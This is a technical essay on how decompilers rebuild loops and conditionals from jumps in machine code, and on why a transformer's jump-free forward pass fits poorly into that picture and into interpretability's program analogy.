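# Control-flow structuring in binaries and parallel computation in transformers

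## What a compiled program and a transformer each contain

A decompiler takes a compiled program, the file of machine instructions that a processor runs, and produces something close to the source code a programmer might have written. The survey *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (Abusabha and Hwang, 2026) traces the field back to Maurice Halstead's D-Neliac decompiler in the 1960s. When the source code is missing, analysts use decompilers to examine malware, look for vulnerabilities, and patch or port software. One stage of decompilation, control-flow structuring, turns the jumps in machine code back into loops, conditionals and switches.

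A transformer is the kind of neural network behind current language models. Training one produces a very large collection of numbers, its parameters. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out from these numbers how the network arrives at its outputs, and they often describe this work as a kind of decompilation. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares it to a programmer turning complicated binaries back into readable source code. Running a network shows its behaviour only on the inputs tried so far. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists goals that need an account of the other inputs too: monitoring a system for signs of dangerous behaviour, changing its mechanisms, and predicting what it will do in unseen situations.

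A compiled program and a transformer differ most in control flow, meaning the order in which operations happen and what that order depends on. Even a very small program shows the difference.

### A five-line function as machine code

The function `sumUp`, which comes from Dive into Systems' *Loops in assembly*, adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n. In the programming language C it fits on five lines:

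```c
int sumUp(int n) {
    int total = 0, i;
    for (i = 1; i <= n; i++) total += i;
    return total;
}
```

It compiles to fifteen instructions for a 32-bit x86 processor. The number in angle brackets is each instruction's distance in bytes from the start of the function. The comments on the right are for the reader and are not in the binary.

```
<+0>   push  %ebp               save the caller's %ebp
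<+1>   mov   %esp,%ebp          point %ebp at this call's memory
<+3>   sub   $0x10,%esp         set aside 16 bytes
<+6>   movl  $0x0,-0x8(%ebp)    total = 0
<+13>  movl  $0x1,-0x4(%ebp)    i = 1
<+20>  jmp   <+32>              go to the test
<+22>  mov   -0x4(%ebp),%eax    fetch i
<+25>  add   %eax,-0x8(%ebp)    total = total + i
<+28>  addl  $0x1,-0x4(%ebp)    i = i + 1
<+32>  mov   -0x4(%ebp),%eax    fetch i
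<+35>  cmp   0x8(%ebp),%eax     compare i with n
<+38>  jle   <+22>              if i <= n, go to <+22>
<+40>  mov   -0x8(%ebp),%eax    result = total
<+43>  leave                    give the memory back
<+44>  ret                      return to the caller
```

An expression like `-0x8(%ebp)` refers to the memory eight bytes below the address in the register `%ebp`. Another register holds the address of the next instruction (`%rip` on 64-bit x86 machines, as lecture slides from Stanford University explain). That address normally advances to the following instruction, but a jump overwrites it. The instruction `jmp` always does this, while `jle` does it only if the preceding comparison came out "less than or equal". Assembly code has no ifs or fors, as Algorithmica's *Loops and Conditionals* points out, so the compiler uses jumps to implement those in the source code.

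The usual way to draw such code comes from IBM, where Frances Allen (1970), in *Control Flow Analysis*, defined a basic block as a linear sequence of instructions with one entry point, the first instruction, and one exit point, the last. Once control enters a block, the whole block runs. A control-flow graph is then a directed graph whose nodes are basic blocks and whose edges are the paths that control can take between them. Cutting `sumUp` after every jump, and before every instruction that a jump leads to, gives four blocks:

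```
           [setup]  total = 0, i = 1         <+0> to <+20>
              |
              v
  +------> [test]   i <= n ?                 <+32> to <+38>
  |           |  \
  |          yes  no ----> [exit]  return    <+40> to <+44>
  |           v
  +------- [body]   add i to total,          <+22> to <+28>
                    add 1 to i
```

A loop appears in this graph only as a cycle, from the test to the body and back. Allen used the term "strongly connected region" for a set of blocks in which every block has a path to every other. She wanted such graphs so that an optimising compiler could determine, for example, whether a piece of code is an inner loop and where it can put an expression that it has moved out of one.

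Compilation discards much of the information in the source code. Three memory slots replace the names `total`, `i` and `n`. The type declarations are also gone, but `jle` is the jump for signed numbers, so the code still shows that `i` and `n` could be negative. The word `for` can't be recovered, because a `while` loop would have produced the same instructions, or nearly the same. Compilers treat the two loops as essentially the same thing, according to the Stanford University slides.

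Conversely, one source loop can take several forms in machine code. In course notes from the University of Hawaii, almost the same summing loop has its test at the top and an unconditional jump back at the bottom. *Complex Control Flow*, from the University of Alaska Fairbanks, gives a shorter form that tests only at the bottom, with a warning that it is no longer equivalent once `n` is a parameter, because the body would run once even when the loop should not run at all. An `if` becomes a comparison and a jump over the code that should not run. Abusabha and Hwang list types, function boundaries and control structures among the information lost in compilation, so traditional decompilers such as Ghidra and Hex-Rays have separate stages for recovering the control-flow graph, inferring types and structuring the control flow.

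Compilation keeps a discrete order of execution that depends on the input. When n = 0, the function runs only the setup, test and exit, executing 12 instructions. When n = 3, it runs the body three times and executes 30 instructions. When n = 1000, it executes 6,012.

### One forward pass of a transformer

A transformer language model takes text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns, at every position, a score for each token that might come next. One run from input to output is a forward pass. For models built like GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, it comes to the following, with one normalisation step left out:

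```
x[i] = E·token[i] + P·position[i]

in each layer, with that layer's own matrices:
    x[i] = x[i] + sum over heads h of O_h·V_h·( sum over j <= i of A_h[i,j]·x[j] )
    x[i] = x[i] + MLP( x[i] )

scores[i] = U·x[i]
```

Every line applies to all positions i at once. E, P, O, V and U are parameter matrices, fixed when training ends.

The top line turns each token into a vector. E has one column for every token in the vocabulary, P has one for every position, and the model adds the token's column to its position's column. The sum, x[i], is the starting value of the residual stream at position i. Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output to it, so at any depth x[i] is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. The vector has hundreds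 of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

Attention heads move information from one position to another. Head h gives every earlier position j a weight A_h[i,j], collects the vectors x[j] in those proportions, and passes the mixture through V_h and O_h before adding it to x[i]. The weights come from the residual stream itself:

```
A_h[i,j] = softmax over j of ( x[i]ᵀ · Q_hᵀ · K_h · x[j] )
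```

Q_h and K_h are two more parameter matrices, and softmax exponentiates a list of scores and divides each result by their sum, so that the weights are positive and add up to one. Q and K determine where a head takes information from, separately from V and O, which determine what it takes. The induction head, a much-studied kind, puts its weight on the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, which helps the model continue a sequence that appeared earlier. All the heads in a layer take the same x as input, and none depends on another's output.

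The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies x[i] by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, called neurons, typically four times as long as x[i]. It then applies a fixed nonlinear function to each neuron and multiplies the list by a second matrix to return it to the original size. GPT-3 alternates attention and MLP for 96 layers. The output step multiplies the final x[i] by U to get one score per vocabulary token, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

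The omitted step, layer normalisation, rescales x[i] before a layer uses it. Elhage and colleagues mostly ignore it. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) translate small trained transformers into a language whose operations mirror attention. They replace layer normalisation with a fixed linear map and find that this tends to do little harm in models that also work on inputs longer than those they were trained on.

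Because layers only add, the result is a sum of their contributions. Elhage and colleagues show this with a transformer that has no layers. Its scores are U·E·token[i], in effect a table of which token tends to follow which. With an attention layer in between, the term U·E remains, and each head adds one further term. In `sumUp`, by contrast, control is in one block at a time, and the loop body contributes nothing on a call where the test fails the first time.

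By Allen's definitions, the whole forward pass is a single basic block, because no computed number decides which operation comes next. Two prompts of equal length, such as a line of arithmetic and a line of verse, go through the same matrix operations in the same order. A longer prompt makes the matrices longer but doesn't change the list of operations. Attention weights differ from prompt to prompt, and the nonlinear function can bring a neuron close to zero, but even when a head gives a position almost no weight, the multiplication by that weight still takes place.

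The software that carries out these multiplications on a chip is an ordinary program with loops over rows and columns, and it has a control-flow graph like any other. Its jumps depend on the sizes of the matrices and hardly at all on their contents. Decompiling it would reveal the architecture but nothing about what training stored in the parameters.

### Olah's table of correspondences

Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at the AI company Anthropic, compared programs with neural networks in an informal note of June 2022, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*. The left and middle columns below come from that note, and the right-hand column adds examples from `sumUp` and the forward pass.

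| Computer program | Neural network | In the two examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Mechanistic interpretability | Recovering the loop; recovering whatever the parameters compute |
| Program binary | Network parameters | The 45 bytes of `sumUp`; the matrices E, P, Q, K, V, O, U and those of the MLPs |
| Virtual machine, processor or interpreter | Network architecture | An x86 processor; the fixed list of operations |
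| Program state, memory | Layer representation, activations | Registers and stack; the vectors x[i] at each layer |
| Variable, memory location | Neuron, feature direction | The slot that held `total`; a direction in x[i] that stands for one quantity |

The table's comparison works best for data. Olah argues that a program's memory is also a high-dimensional space, and that people can understand it only because they can divide it into variables that make sense one at a time. He concludes that a network's activations must be divided into features in the same way, and that finding these features is arguably the central task. It is less clear how cleanly activations can be divided, since networks appear to store more features than they have dimensions (superposition).

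The table has no row for control flow, which also fits badly into the existing rows. In `sumUp` the jumps are part of the binary, so changing the few bytes at <+20> or <+38> would make the same processor run the blocks in another order. Parameters, the binary's counterpart, set the numbers in each multiplication but cannot change the sequence of multiplications. The architecture determines that sequence, which is identical in two networks of the same design even if they have learned entirely different things. A processor will run any program it is given, whereas an architecture looks more like one particular straight-line program with blanks for the constants. The row for state also has a gap, because a running program's state includes the address of the next instruction and the activations contain no such entry. They don't need one, since the order of the layers is fixed.

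Olah offered the table as a list of some parallels and was mainly interested in variables, so it would be unfair to hold this against him. He went through it again in a talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), where he also said that he did not know much about reverse-engineering ordinary software. In an answer that bears directly on control flow, he told the audience that the counterpart of a statement like `i = 1` is the weights, which in a vision network define a car detector in terms of detectors for windows, wheels and car bodies. This describes an assignment well, but a program made up only of assignments is one basic block, as is the forward pass.

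In the same talk, Olah points out that programs typically have source code and networks do not. A software engineer turns goals into source code and then compiles it into a binary. Training goes directly from an objective to parameters, and "there was never anything like source code in the middle". Sharkey and colleagues add that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. A network can still contain an algorithm. Their example is a small transformer that learned to do modular addition (addition that wraps round, like hours on a clock) using a Fourier transform, a method that nobody had programmed in and that researchers understood only in retrospect.

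Anyone with the C file can check whether `sumUp` contains a loop. A transformer has no such file, so looking for control flow in one has to mean asking whether anything in its forward pass, which has no jumps, plays the role of a branch, a loop or a function call. The table's row for variables is a place to start, since a feature could carry the truth value of `i <= n`. The table doesn't show whether anything later in the pass depends on that feature the way the loop body depends on `jle`.

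## How decompilers rebuild loops and conditionals from jumps

Finding a loop in a transformer's forward pass requires a definition of "loop" that does not depend on the keyword `while`. Decompilers already use such definitions, because compilation removes the keyword. Control-flow structuring takes a control-flow graph and decides, from its blocks and edges alone, which parts to print as loops and which as conditionals. It must also handle the parts that are neither.

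### Dominance, back edges and regions

A block d dominates a block b if every path from the start of the function to b goes through d. Every block dominates itself. Schwartz, Lee and colleagues build their decompiler Phoenix on this relation in *Native x86 Decompilation Using Semantics-Preserving Structural Analysis and Iterative Control-Flow Structuring* (2013). In the four-block function `sumUp`, the test dominates the body and the exit. The body does not dominate the exit, because control goes straight from the test to the exit when n = 0. A block p post-dominates b if every path from b to the end of the function goes through p. The nearest other block that post-dominates a test is where the test's branches meet again.

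An edge from s to d is a back edge if d dominates s. A back edge defines a loop, which consists of d (the header) and every block that can reach s without going through d. `sumUp` has one back edge, from the body to the test, so its loop consists of the test and the body.

Some cycles contain no back edge:

```
        [0]
       /   \
      v     v
    [1] <-> [2]
```

Control can enter this cycle at 1 or at 2, so neither block dominates the other. A graph is irreducible if it contains a cycle with more than one entry, and reducible otherwise. C's loop statements all have a single entry, so a decompiler has to change an irreducible graph before printing it as loops. *SoK: No Goto, No Cry?* (Behner, Enders and Padilla, 2025), a survey of structuring methods, notes that copying code always works. In the graph above, adding a second copy of block 2, used only when control arrives from 0, leaves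 block 1 as the cycle's only entry.

A region is a part of the graph with one entry and one place where control goes after leaving it. The test and body of `sumUp` form a region. Every C loop or conditional in its plain form is also a region, but many regions don't match any C construct.

### Matching patterns and collapsing them

Structural analysis began as a way to speed up data-flow analysis in optimising compilers, and decompiler developers adopted it later. It uses a set of patterns, each describing the shape that one construct leaves in a control-flow graph. An if-else, for instance, leaves a diamond, in which a test branches to two blocks that both lead to the same block. The algorithm visits blocks further down the graph first, so it handles inner constructs before outer ones. At each block it tries the patterns, and when one fits, it replaces the matching blocks with a single node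 and starts again on the smaller graph.

For `sumUp` this takes two replacements:

```
setup -> test <-> body, test -> exit        test and body fit "while"
setup -> (while i <= n: body) -> exit       three nodes in a row fit "sequence"
(setup; while i <= n: body; exit)           one node left
```

Phoenix has patterns for sequences, ifs with and without an else, two kinds of switch, and three kinds of loop. It checks the conditions on the edges as well as the shape of the graph. An if-else needs two outgoing conditions that are exact opposites, because a switch with the cases x = 2 and x = 3 can have the same diamond shape.

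Schwartz and colleagues found that earlier descriptions of the algorithm could change what a program does. In their example, a loop has two exits, one taken when x = 1 and the other, tested later, taken when y = 2. The older algorithm collapses the whole loop into one node with two outgoing edges, which looks like the top of an if-else. If x = 1 and y = 2 both hold, the original program leaves by the x exit, but the collapsed graph allows either edge. This is harmless in a compiler that uses the graph only to find which blocks can reach which, but it makes a decompiler produce wrong code. Phoenix therefore collapses such a loop only after turning each exit into a `break` or a goto inside the body, so that the loop has no outgoing edges. This and similar repairs raised the number of programs that Phoenix decompiled correctly from 46 to 60, out of 107 standard Linux utilities (the GNU coreutils).

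The harder problem comes when no pattern fits. Behner and colleagues illustrate it with a small function called `test2`, which takes two parameters, a1 and a2, and in which block 1 prints "1", block 2 prints "2", and so on:

```
            [1]
             |
         a1 == 1 ? ----- no -----+
             |                   |
            yes                  |
             |                   v
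         a2 == 1 ? ----- no --->[2]
             |                   |
            yes              a1 == 1 ? --- no ---+
             |                   |               |
            [3]                 yes              |
             |                   v               v
             +----------------->[5]             [4]
                                 |               |
                                [6]<-------------+
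```

Decompilers usually have a pattern that merges the upper two tests into `a1 == 1 && a2 == 1`. Structural analysis can then go no further. The test below block 2 would form a diamond with blocks 4, 5 and 6, but block 5 has an extra edge from block 3.

Phoenix gets out of this by removing an edge and writing a goto in its place, so that the program still behaves as if the edge were there. Suppose that the edge from 4 to 6 goes. Now "if a1 is not 1, run block 4 and jump" is an if without an else. It forms a sequence with block 2, this sequence and block 3 are the two sides of a diamond that ends at block 5, and the rest is a straight line. Hex-Rays and Ghidra both arrive at this version:

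```
print 1
if (a1 == 1 && a2 == 1)
    print 3
else {
    print 2
    if (a1 != 1) { print 4; goto L1 }
}
print 5
L1: print 6
```

Removing the edge from 3 to 5 would also have worked, but it would have put the label inside one branch of an if. As a last resort, Phoenix removes edges, where possible ones where neither end dominates the other, on the grounds that the remaining edges then reflect more structure. Both candidates in `test2` fit that description, so either could be removed under this rule.

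Adding one well-placed goto can free a large part of the graph for further matching. Schwartz and colleagues counted 40 gotos in 8,676 functions with this step and 1,229 without it. The figure of 40 makes the method look better than it is, because it covers only functions whose output could be recompiled. Yakdan, Eschweiler and colleagues (2015), in *No More Gotos*, recounted the gotos in Phoenix's output and left out duplicate functions. They found 31 gotos in the 785 recompilable functions and 4,231 in a wider set of 1,821.

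### Reaching conditions

Yakdan and colleagues built a decompiler, DREAM, that needs no patterns to find conditionals. For each block in a region without cycles, it computes the block's reaching condition, the Boolean formula that is true exactly when control arrives there. Blocks in such a region can always stand in an order in which every block comes after all its predecessors. DREAM goes through them in that order and applies one rule, where h is the region's entry:

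```
c(h) = true
c(n) = OR, over every predecessor v of n, of ( c(v) AND label(v,n) )
```

An edge's label is the condition under which control takes it, and an edge without a test has the label "true". Control reaches a node n if it reaches some predecessor of n and then takes the edge to n.

For `test2`, let A stand for a1 == 1 and B for a2 == 1:

| Block | From the rule | Simplified |
|---|---|---|
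| 3 | A ∧ B | A ∧ B |
| 2 | ¬A ∨ (A ∧ ¬B) | ¬(A ∧ B) |
| 5 | (A ∧ B) ∨ (¬(A ∧ B) ∧ A) | A |
| 4 | ¬(A ∧ B) ∧ ¬A | ¬A |
| 6 | A ∨ ¬A | true |

Block 2 has two incoming edges, one from each of the upper tests, and its two terms together mean that at least one of A and B is false. Block 5 also has two incoming edges. Control comes from block 3 when both conditions hold, or from the lower test when A holds and B doesn't. A holds in both cases, so block 5's condition simplifies to A.

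DREAM then writes the blocks in order, each behind its own guard:

```
print 1
if (A ∧ B)     print 3
if (¬(A ∧ B))  print 2
if (A)         print 5
if (¬A)        print 4
print 6
```

This list has no nesting and no jumps between distant places. It is a relative of if-conversion, in which a compiler replaces a branch by computing both sides and selecting a result with a condition. It is also tedious to read, so DREAM merges the guards. It looks first for pairs of blocks with opposite conditions and turns each pair into an if-else. Where several conditions share a factor, as in c ∧ R and c ∧ S, it puts the blocks inside one `if (c)` and leaves only R and S to test there. Comparisons of one variable with several constants can become a switch. `test2` needs only the pairs:

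```
print 1
if (a1 == 1 && a2 == 1) print 3
else                    print 2
if (a1 == 1)            print 5
else                    print 4
print 6
```

The graph tests a1 again only on the path through block 2, whereas this code tests it again on every path. That is safe as long as a1 keeps its value. Behner and colleagues write that the output becomes invalid if block 2 changes a1, but tracing the two cases by hand gives a different result:

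| Change | Start | Graph prints | Code prints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block 2 sets a1 to 7 | a1 = 1, a2 = 0 | 1 2 4 6 | 1 2 4 6 |
| Block 3 sets a1 to 7 | a1 = 1, a2 = 1 | 1 3 5 6 | 1 3 4 6 |

If block 2 changes a1, the printed code still works, because the graph also tests a1 after block 2. But the condition for block 5 no longer simplifies to A, because A now stands for two different facts, a1 == 1 at the top and a1 == 1 after block 2. If we call the later one A′, the condition is (A ∧ B) ∨ (¬(A ∧ B) ∧ A′). In the first row, A is true at the start, so block 5 should run according to the simplified formula, but block 4 runs instead. If block 3 changes a1, the code itself breaks, because it tests a1 again after block 3, while the graph goes straight from block 3 to block 5.

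Yakdan and colleagues anticipated this kind of side effect. When a condition occurs more than once in the output, DREAM checks whether anything on a path between the two uses could change its variables. If so, it stores the first result in a new Boolean variable and reuses that. Saving `t = (a1 == 1)` before block 3 and later testing `t` repairs the second row. In the first row the same repair would introduce an error, because `t` would still be true after block 2, so block 5 would run. A decompiler must treat the test after block 2 as a new condition, even though its text is the same.

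### From endless loops to while loops

Reaching conditions work only where there are no cycles, so DREAM opens up a loop before it structures the body. It begins with the blocks on the cycle and adds others that control can reach only from inside the loop, stopping once a single successor remains or nothing more qualifies. Every edge to that successor becomes a `break`. The body now has no cycles and goes through the procedure for acyclic regions. DREAM wraps the result in `while (1)` and rewrites it with a short list of rules until none applies:

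- If the body begins with `if (c) break`, the loop becomes `while (not c)`.
- If the body ends with `if (c) break`, the loop becomes `do ... while (not c)`.
- If the body is an if-else on c and only the else side contains a `break`, the other side becomes an inner `while (c)` loop, followed by the else side.
- If every path through the body ends in a `break`, the code never repeats, and the loop disappears.

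For `sumUp`, the decompiler starts with `while (1) { if (i > n) break; total += i; i++; }`. The rule for a leading `break` turns this into `while (i <= n)`. A later step prints a `for` loop when the loop condition and the last statement of the body use the same variable, as they do here with `i`. So the decompiler can give `sumUp` a `for` loop without any evidence that the programmer wrote one.

The method does best on loops with complicated conditions. Yakdan and colleagues wrote a small function whose loop continues under one limit when a is greater than 1 and under another when it isn't. The version of Hex-Rays that they tested printed a `while` loop with one goto leading out of it and a second one leading back in from below. DREAM computed the condition for leaving the loop and negated it:

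```
while ((a <= 1 && b <= 100) || (a > 1 && b <= 10))
```

Across the 1,821 coreutils functions that all three decompilers could process, DREAM produced no gotos, while Hex-Rays produced 2,949 and Phoenix produced 4,231. DREAM's output was also shorter, at 107,000 lines compared with 135,000 for Hex-Rays and 164,000 for Phoenix. Fewer gotos may not make the output better, however, and SAILR, a later decompiler, removes only the gotos that compiler optimisations caused.

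### Four remedies for a region that fits nothing

Behner and colleagues list four ways to deal with a region that has no direct translation into C: a goto, a copy of some code, a repeated condition, or an extra variable that records where control should go next. Any of them alone could in principle handle every single-entry graph. For example, a decompiler could turn every edge into an `if (condition) goto`, or copy blocks until no block has more than one incoming edge apart from back edges. The results would be unreadable, so in practice a decompiler has to decide how much of each to use.

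`test2` also has a version with copied code. Block 5 causes the trouble because control can get there from two places, so each place gets its own block 5:

```
print 1
if (a1 != 1 || a2 != 1) {
    print 2
    if (a1 == 1) print 5
    else         print 4
} else {
    print 3
    print 5
}
print 6
```

(The published listing has `&&` in the first condition. That would print 3 instead of 2 when a1 is 1 and a2 is 0, so it must be a typo for `||`.) This version tests a1 where the graph does and stays correct whichever block changes it. However, it duplicates block 5, which is one print statement here but might be forty lines long in another function.

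*A Comb for Decompiled C Code* (Gussoni, Di Federico and colleagues, 2020) describes a decompiler, built on the rev.ng framework, that uses copying blocks as its main tool. According to the paper's slides, every test must dominate all the blocks between it and the point where its branches meet again. The decompiler copies any of these blocks that control can also reach without passing through the test. In `test2`, the branches of the lower test meet at block 6. That test dominates block 4 but not block 5, which control can also enter from block 3, so block 5 gets a copy.

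The same rule applies to the test of a2. Block 2 lies below that test but can also be reached from the first test, so the rule calls for copies of block 2 and of what follows it. A later pass removes some of this duplication by finding nested ifs whose branches contain copies of the same block and merging them into one `if` with `&&`. For loops, the decompiler copies blocks to remove extra entrances. It then works on one loop at a time, replacing jumps out and jumps back with `break` and `continue`, so that combing is only applied to graphs without cycles.

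On the coreutils, rev.ng's copying produced no gotos, while Ghidra and IDA (which includes Hex-Rays) produced between 1,010 and 2,622 depending on the optimisation level. Functions grew by 7% on average in unoptimised code and by 32% at the highest optimisation level. Behner and colleagues object that the copying is too aggressive because it can duplicate entire loops, which an analyst has to read twice and recognise as the same.

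Repeating conditions can make a block's guard very long. *Restructuring the Binary Ninja Decompiler* describes a switch on y with seven cases, where an edge from elsewhere also leads into the default block. Control reaches that block if x is 4, or if x is at most 0 and y is none of the seven values, so its guard needs nine comparisons, two on x and seven on y. Each further case adds another comparison, and a surrounding `if` multiplies the terms. Up to version 4.0, the Binary Ninja decompiler used a method much like DREAM's and inserted a goto whenever the conditions threatened to grow too large. Its developers then discovered that the method may not be sound once any goto is present. Their replacement works directly on the graph and can merge tests, repeat a condition, copy a block or insert a goto, one step at a time. In the switch example, copying the default block is enough to avoid the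 long guard.

An extra variable helps mostly with exits from nested loops. C's `break` leaves only the innermost loop, and in another of Behner and colleagues' examples, `test3`, a condition inside the inner loop ends both. DREAM handles it like this:

```
print 1
while (a <= 99) {
    print 2
    while (true) {
        if (b > 19)  { exit = 0; break }
        print 3
        if (c <= 49) { exit = 1; break }
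        print 4
    }
    if (exit != 0) break
}
print 5
```

The variable `exit` corresponds to nothing in the original computation. It only records which way control left the inner loop, for use by later code. Ghidra instead prints a `goto` out of both loops, which Behner and colleagues consider far more suitable here. A decompiler could take the use of such variables to the extreme by turning the program counter into ordinary data, with a single variable that holds the number of the next block and one big loop that looks up the number and runs that block.

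### Why no remedy is best everywhere

Behner and colleagues argue that trying all four remedies on each difficult region and keeping the best result would fail even with a perfect measure of quality, because a choice that improves one region can make a larger one worse. Their example is a function, `test1`, that contains a single switch. The compiler used a jump table for the small case values and a separate comparison for the value 125, and several edges lead to the shared default block. SAILR copies the default block early, which produces a clean switch for the small values but leaves case 125 outside it in an if-else. dewolf, a decompiler in the DREAM tradition, doesn't copy the block and recovers the whole switch.

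To be sure of the best output, a decompiler would have to follow every combination of choices to the end. With 100 blocks and only two options at each, that makes 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, which would take about 10¹⁵ days at ten billion per second. Functions of this size are common. In the malware collection Malpedia, 70% of the samples contain at least one. A decompiler also has difficulty determining when to use a remedy, because failing to find a direct translation of an acyclic region doesn't prove that none exists. According to Behner and colleagues, `test2` has a direct translation (DREAM's output), but both Hex-Rays and Ghidra miss it.

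The argument against a perfect method is convincing, but it doesn't show how much the imperfect ones lose. Behner and colleagues ran ten decompilers on 1,000 malware functions, with a limit of five minutes per function. DREAM timed out on 19.5% of them and dewolf on 21.1%, compared with 2.1% for Hex-Rays and 1.2% for Ghidra. Long conditions alone don't seem to explain the gap, because Phoenix, which matches patterns, timed out on 20.5%. The versions of Phoenix and DREAM tested were written in Python, which probably explains part of it. The comparison did not check whether the decompiled code was correct.

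Behner and colleagues recommend keeping all four remedies available and choosing among them by rules of thumb, perhaps limiting copying to code without branches. Binary Ninja's developers also say that many graphs may have no single right answer. In their 2026 survey, Abusabha and Hwang still list six families of structuring methods.

### The premises of control-flow structuring

Behner and colleagues excluded functions with a single basic block from their sample because they contain nothing to structure. A transformer's forward pass is such a function, so every algorithm described above would return it unchanged, as one long sequence without a guard. Finding more structure would require looking for conditions among the numbers inside the block, and the method's assumptions about conditions and control would then matter.

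Control-flow structuring assumes that one block is active at a time. When control leaves a test, it takes one edge, and the code that the other edges lead to does not run. This is what an if-else means, and Phoenix's patterns enforce it by requiring opposite conditions on the two edges. If two outgoing edges can be open together, as in the faulty treatment of the loop with two exits, the printed if-else no longer describes the graph.

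Simplifying block 5's condition to A also requires every condition to be either true or false. Suppose instead that conditions could be any number from 0 to 1, with multiplication for "and", addition for "or" along separate paths, and 1 − x for "not". If A = 0.5 and B = 1, blocks 2 and 3 each get a weight of 0.5. Half of block 2's weight goes on to block 5, which ends up with 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, whereas the simplified condition, A, is 0.5. The results differ because A appears twice on the path through block 2, and the repetition changes the result unless A × A = A, which holds only for 0 and 1.

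Finally, the output must behave exactly as the input does. Schwartz and colleagues call a structuring algorithm "semantics-preserving" if it guarantees this. Since each of the four remedies must preserve behavior, a decompiler can choose among them purely for readability. The requirement also rules out a simpler program that is right on nearly all inputs. In practice, researchers have to rely on test suites instead of a proof. Yakdan and colleagues ran 1,530 functions from the coreutils source code through DREAM's structuring algorithm, replaced the originals with the results, and recompiled. The restructured programs passed every test in the suite, and the algorithm had removed all 129 gotos from those functions.

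## Original source or readable code as the standard for rebuilt structure

The three versions of `test2`, one with a goto, one with a repeated condition and one with a copied block, all print the same numbers as long as nothing changes a1, so we can't choose between them by checking that they behave correctly. Decompiler researchers have used two other standards to choose, how close the result is to the code the programmer wrote and how easily a person can read it.

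### Where unwanted gotos come from

Basque, Bajaj and colleagues (2024), in *Ahoy SAILR! There is No Need to DREAM of C*, argue that decompiled code should stay close to the original source. Programmers write gotos (version 6.1 of the Linux kernel contains 3,754), so a decompiler that removes every goto also removes some that were in the source. By this standard, the only faulty gotos are spurious ones, which appear in the output but not in the source.

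To trace the spurious gotos, Basque and colleagues compiled the coreutils with GCC at its usual optimisation level, O2, and ran Hex-Rays on 1,150 functions. The output contained 3,002 gotos. GCC can save a copy of the program after each of its passes, so they could search these copies for the pass that had led to a given goto. They then switched that optimisation off, recompiled and counted the gotos again.

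| Optimisation switched off, on top of those above | Gotos left |
|---|---|
| None | 3,002 |
| Jump threading | 2,121 |
| Common subexpression elimination | 1,790 |
| Switch conversion | 1,765 |
| Cross jumping | 1,046 |
| Reordering of frequently used paths | 708 |
| Loop header optimisations | 629 |
| Inlining of built-in functions | 602 |

The size of each drop depends partly on the order of the rows. Two further causes remain at the end. The first is that GCC rewrites some switches as nested tests, and no option turns this off. The second is that GCC treats functions such as `exit` as never returning, while a decompiler without that information adds an edge from the call to code that control can't reach from there.

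Jump threading, the first optimisation in the table, saves a test whose result is already certain:

```
before                   after
if (a && b) print 1      if (a && b) { print 1; print 2; goto L1 }
print 2                  print 2
if (b) print 3           if (b) { L1: print 3 }
print 4                  print 4
```

If a and b both hold at the first test, b must also hold at the second, so the compiler gives the first branch its own copy of "print 2" and a jump past the second test. The program runs slightly faster, but no C construct matches the new edge.

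SAILR, Basque and colleagues' structuring algorithm, reverses this step. After a first round of pattern matching, it searches near the remaining gotos for pairs of statements that read and write the same locations, and extends each match to the largest duplicated piece. Both copies must lead to the same place, at least one of them through a goto. SAILR then merges the copies and restores the condition for reaching them. In the example, control should reach "print 3" if a ∧ b holds, or if a ∧ b does not hold but b does. That simplifies to b, the programmer's original condition.

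In cross jumping, the compiler merges identical pieces of code, such as several `return -1` statements. SAILR reverses this by copying the merged code back to where it was. It limits the copying of function endings because C programmers often write gotos to a shared block of cleanup code, and those gotos should be kept. SAILR structures the graph again after each repair, since one optimisation can hide another.

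### Distance from the source on 7,355 functions

Graph edit distance measures how close the decompiler's output is to the source. It is the smallest number of changes, each adding or deleting one node or edge, that turns the control-flow graph of one into that of the other. If the programmer had written `test2` with the goto, output with the same goto would have distance 0. The version that copies block 5 would have distance 2, because block 3 and the copy form one longer block that leads directly to block 6, which removes one edge and adds another.

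Exact distances take too long to compute for graphs with more than about 12 nodes. Basque and colleagues therefore split each function into regions, compute a distance for each region (an approximate one if the region is still too large) and add up the results. They tested the decompilers on functions from 26 popular Debian packages, using their own implementations of Phoenix, DREAM and rev.ng's method:

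| | Gotos | Boolean operators | Calls | Mean distance | Median distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 1,367 | 6,180 | 53,995 | 0 | 0 |
| SAILR | 2,673 | 3,980 | 52,558 | 22.64 | 8 |
| Hex-Rays | 6,115 | 4,279 | 52,508 | 22.52 | 8 |
| Ghidra | 6,575 | 4,850 | 53,202 | 25.5 | 7 |
| Phoenix | 8,497 | 2,685 | 51,167 | 22.64 | 8 |
| DREAM | 0 | 43,661 | 51,204 | 45.99 | 10 |
| rev.ng | 0 | 2,003 | 166,798 | 71.29 | 8 |

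Removing every goto moved the output away from the source. DREAM's mean distance from the source is twice that of Hex-Rays, and its output has seven times as many Boolean operators as the source because it repeats conditions. The output of rev.ng's method has three times as many function calls because it copies code. The medians are much closer together, so a minority of functions must account for most of the difference. The approximation used to measure distance may also exaggerate the difference. In a small example based on the Linux scheduler, DREAM's exact distance was 21 and the estimate was 38. The operator and call counts don't depend on the approximation, but they also indicate that the output moved away from the source.

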